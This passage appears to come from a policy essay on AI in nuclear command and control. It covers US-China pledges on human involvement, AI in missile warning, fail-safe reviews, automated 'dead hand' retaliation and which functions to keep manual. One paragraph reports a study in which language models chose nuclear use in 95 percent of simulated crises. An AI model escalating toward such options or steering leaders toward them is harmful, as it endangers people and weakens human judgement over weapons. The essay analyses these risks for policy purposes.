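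Presidents Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, by the account of Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise is broader because it would apply to each of the 13,000 targets in Iran, while the second might apply only to the decision to begin the campaign.

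No agreed text settles which he meant. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves open | Form |
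|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Informing and carrying out a president's decision | How far AI may shape the information | Executive policy |
| US law, 2024 | Weapon functions, validation of orders, carrying out the decision | Warning, analysis and planning | Statement of policy |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Nuclear targeting and warning | Not law by mid-October |
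| US and China, 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | The information behind a decision | Public statement |
| US and China, 2026 | Major military operations, perhaps all military decisions | What counts as involvement | Spoken account |

A president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI summary could keep all these promises, as long as an officer had passed the summary on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, governments could promise that their leaders will always receive satellite and radar reports separately from any AI summary. Other countries could not easily verify this, but each country's own inspectors would have something definite to check.

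### How far AI has got

Scharre and Depp write that nuclear operations are, for now, "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopts AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They do mention some progress, such as the use of AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The head of STRATCOM gave a different impression in March 2026, calling AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes this in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since STRATCOM analyses a lot of data that never becomes part of a warning or an order. Hays found in January 2026 that no one had explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points.

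Missile warning is where AI is most likely to spread. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The Pentagon has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

The Pentagon's general AI strategy also favours speed. Kraus quotes its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a poor rule for nuclear warning, where a mistake could lead to a launch that nobody can recall, though it may be reasonable for supply software, where someone can usually correct a mistake.

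### Less automation for resilience

The best argument for keeping nuclear command simple is that a war would damage the data AI depends on. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that an adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and that sensors and communications links are very vulnerable once fighting starts. An AI system would then have to work with gaps and deceptions unlike anything in its training data. Schwartz and Horowitz add that there is little real data on nuclear war to train it on. Danzig's case for stripped-down systems rests on similar reasoning.

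People can also fail because they have too much data. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing about the evidence of nuclear warheads there. O'Brien opposes automated launch but uses this case to argue for automated analysis.

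More automation might therefore have lowered the risk of a disastrous attack. But the task was to match two sightings of one ship, and a searchable index could have done that without being connected to a weapon. The resilience argument is strongest for equipment that has to work during an attack, such as the links that carry orders. It is much weaker for intelligence work that analysts do over weeks, when they have time to check what the software finds.

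### AI in warning but not in launch

Many people would let AI help with warning and planning but keep it out of the decision to launch. Agahi describes how AI might prevent false alarms. Software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, compare its heat with that of earlier launches, and detect when a sensor's readings look faulty.

Past false alarms give a rough idea of how much this would help:

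- Software would very probably have caught the false missile counts of June 1980, but the simple comparison that NORAD added afterwards would have been enough.
- AI might have recognised the sunlit clouds of 1983 if its training data had included similar reflections, but the Soviet satellite system was new.
- The simulated attack data of 1979 would probably have fooled AI that saw nothing else, because the simulation was supposed to look like an attack.
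- AI could not have supplied Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, which was what the Russian radar crews lacked.

AI would thus be most useful against faulty sensors and natural effects. Agahi similarly says that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

A good filter would also leave warning officers with less practice for difficult cases. If software had settled nine in ten of the cases behind their 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, they would have held only about 150. The software could instead rank doubtful tracks without deleting them, and instructors could use the cases it had settled as exercises.

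Planning carries a different risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. It cites a King's College London study in which language models "reached for the nuclear trigger" in 95 percent of simulated crises. The study is weak evidence about launch, because chatbots do not control nuclear weapons. It is more relevant to planning, because software with the same tendency could present nuclear options to a president more often than a human planner would. A ban limited to the launch decision would not prevent that.

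### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, thinks the debate about a "human in the loop" is too narrow. In September 2026, its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

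The proposal's main strength is that reviewers would follow information through the whole system instead of looking only at the final decision. They could find, for example, that AI had produced both the intelligence report and the target list that a commander treated as separate evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review could bring both groups together.

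But a review can identify a hazard without getting anyone to remove it, as the slow retrofits of older warheads and the repeated Minuteman communications failure showed. AI also changes faster than warheads. If a warning centre updated its software every month but was reviewed every five years, reviewers would see one version in 60.

Governments could reduce both problems by requiring a new review before any major software change and making a named official respond to each recommendation by a fixed date. Independence will be harder to achieve because most people with the necessary clearances work for the organisations under review. A fail-safe review still seems worthwhile, since it needs no agreement with an adversary and can recommend either more automation or less.

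### Automation as a deterrent

Some strategists see a military advantage in giving up human control. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an automated system that would guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack. They worried that new Russian weapons could destroy American leaders or forces before anyone ordered a response. If an attacker knew that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, it would gain less from trying.

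O'Brien replied that the new weapons change warning times less than claimed. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports but can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades.

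The Soviet Perimetr system, often spelled Perimeter, was less automatic than its nickname "Dead Hand" suggests. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked in four steps:

1. Someone activated the system.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
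4. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

This design could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. And because the system required a nuclear explosion, a radar that mistook the moon for missiles could not have triggered it. But an accidental nuclear explosion near the leadership could also have cut the link, which would have met both conditions. The official in the bunker would then have been the only safeguard, and would have had very little information.

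Automation could also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO attacked its forces there. In one version President Putin controlled the weapons, while in the other an AI system would launch them automatically. They ran three experiments:

| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
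|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No; on average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent either way | Yes; support for defying the threat fell by about nine points |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarised the automated threats as more credible and more likely to make respondents back down. This simplifies the results, since only the first experiment found both effects. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, and its opponent might assume that someone could still switch the system off.

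Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other states may be tempted by automated launch, but do not recommend it. Their results justify some concern, especially because Russia has made no pledge against automated launch. The results do not show that the United States would gain by copying such a system. The United States already has submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so automation would add little to deterrence while creating a new way to start a war by mistake.

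### When a slower step helps

A delay can prevent an error if new information arrives in the meantime, although supporters of automation often argue that people are too slow for modern war. If officers wait about ten minutes after a satellite warning for the radars, they get evidence from a different kind of sensor, whereas in a two-minute pause they would mostly reread the same data.

In 1979, NORAD needed eight minutes to rule out an attack. That would fit within the 30-minute flight of a missile from Russia, though it would use up much of a president's time to decide. If a missile from a nearby submarine arrived in 15 minutes, the same wait would take more than half its flight. A fixed rule to wait eight minutes would therefore be reasonable for a missile from Russia but possibly too slow for one from a nearby submarine.

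An enemy has more reason to strike first because of a delay only if the delay would let it destroy weapons that could otherwise retaliate. Suppose one country has 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea. If it waited out an attack and lost every silo, it could still retaliate with the 800 at sea, so an attacker would gain little from the delay. Suppose another country has 50 warheads, all in silos. If it waited, it might lose them all, and its enemy might decide a surprise attack was worth the risk.

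The second country does need speed, but automated launch would be a dangerous way to achieve it. It could instead make its weapons mobile or put some of them at sea. For leaders who fear that an attack would kill them before they could give an order, O’Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, a president's aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters of instruction for submarine captains. Most of these measures mainly cost money, but the letters would also make unauthorised use somewhat easier, because a captain could act without a new order.

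AI could give people more time to make judgements. If it cut three minutes from the analysis of a warning, a president with ten minutes to decide could have thirteen. But commanders might expect an answer three minutes sooner, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI could shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up. Whoever buys the software should decide in advance who gets the time it saves, and exercises should include a check on whether those people get it.

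### Five functions compared

The best division of work differs along the chain of command:

| Function | Work for machines | Work to keep manual | Main danger of too little automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tracking objects, filtering clutter, finding faulty sensors | Comparing the original readings from two kinds of sensor | Missed attacks |
| Analysis | Searching, matching and ranking reports | Checking sources; recording a judgement before reading the AI's | Evidence that nobody connects |
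| Communications | Routing messages around damage, detecting intruders | Operating a simple backup link | Orders that arrive late or not at all |
| Authentication | Conventional encryption and code checks | Two people comparing sealed codes | Delay |
| Launch | Guidance, timing and locks | The decision to launch and the crews' actions | Loss of weapons before they can launch |

Sensing needs the most automation, because nobody could pick out a rocket's plume by hand from a continuous stream of satellite data. In analysis, AI is most valuable for finding reports that people would miss, and most dangerous when people read its summary instead of those reports.

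AI could search a country's own communications network for weaknesses, one of the more optimistic uses that Schwartz and Horowitz mention. The search should run on a copy of the network, since testing on a live system helped cause the 1979 false alert. The backup link should not depend on software that can reroute messages, because that software can also send them to the wrong place.

Authentication is the clearest case for keeping AI out, because conventional software can check exactly whether a code matches. An AI system that judged an order "probably genuine" would add unnecessary uncertainty.

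Automating the launch crews would also gain very little, because land-based missiles can already launch within two minutes of an order. Automation could save at most those two minutes of a 30-minute warning, and it would remove the officers who can stop an unauthorised launch command.
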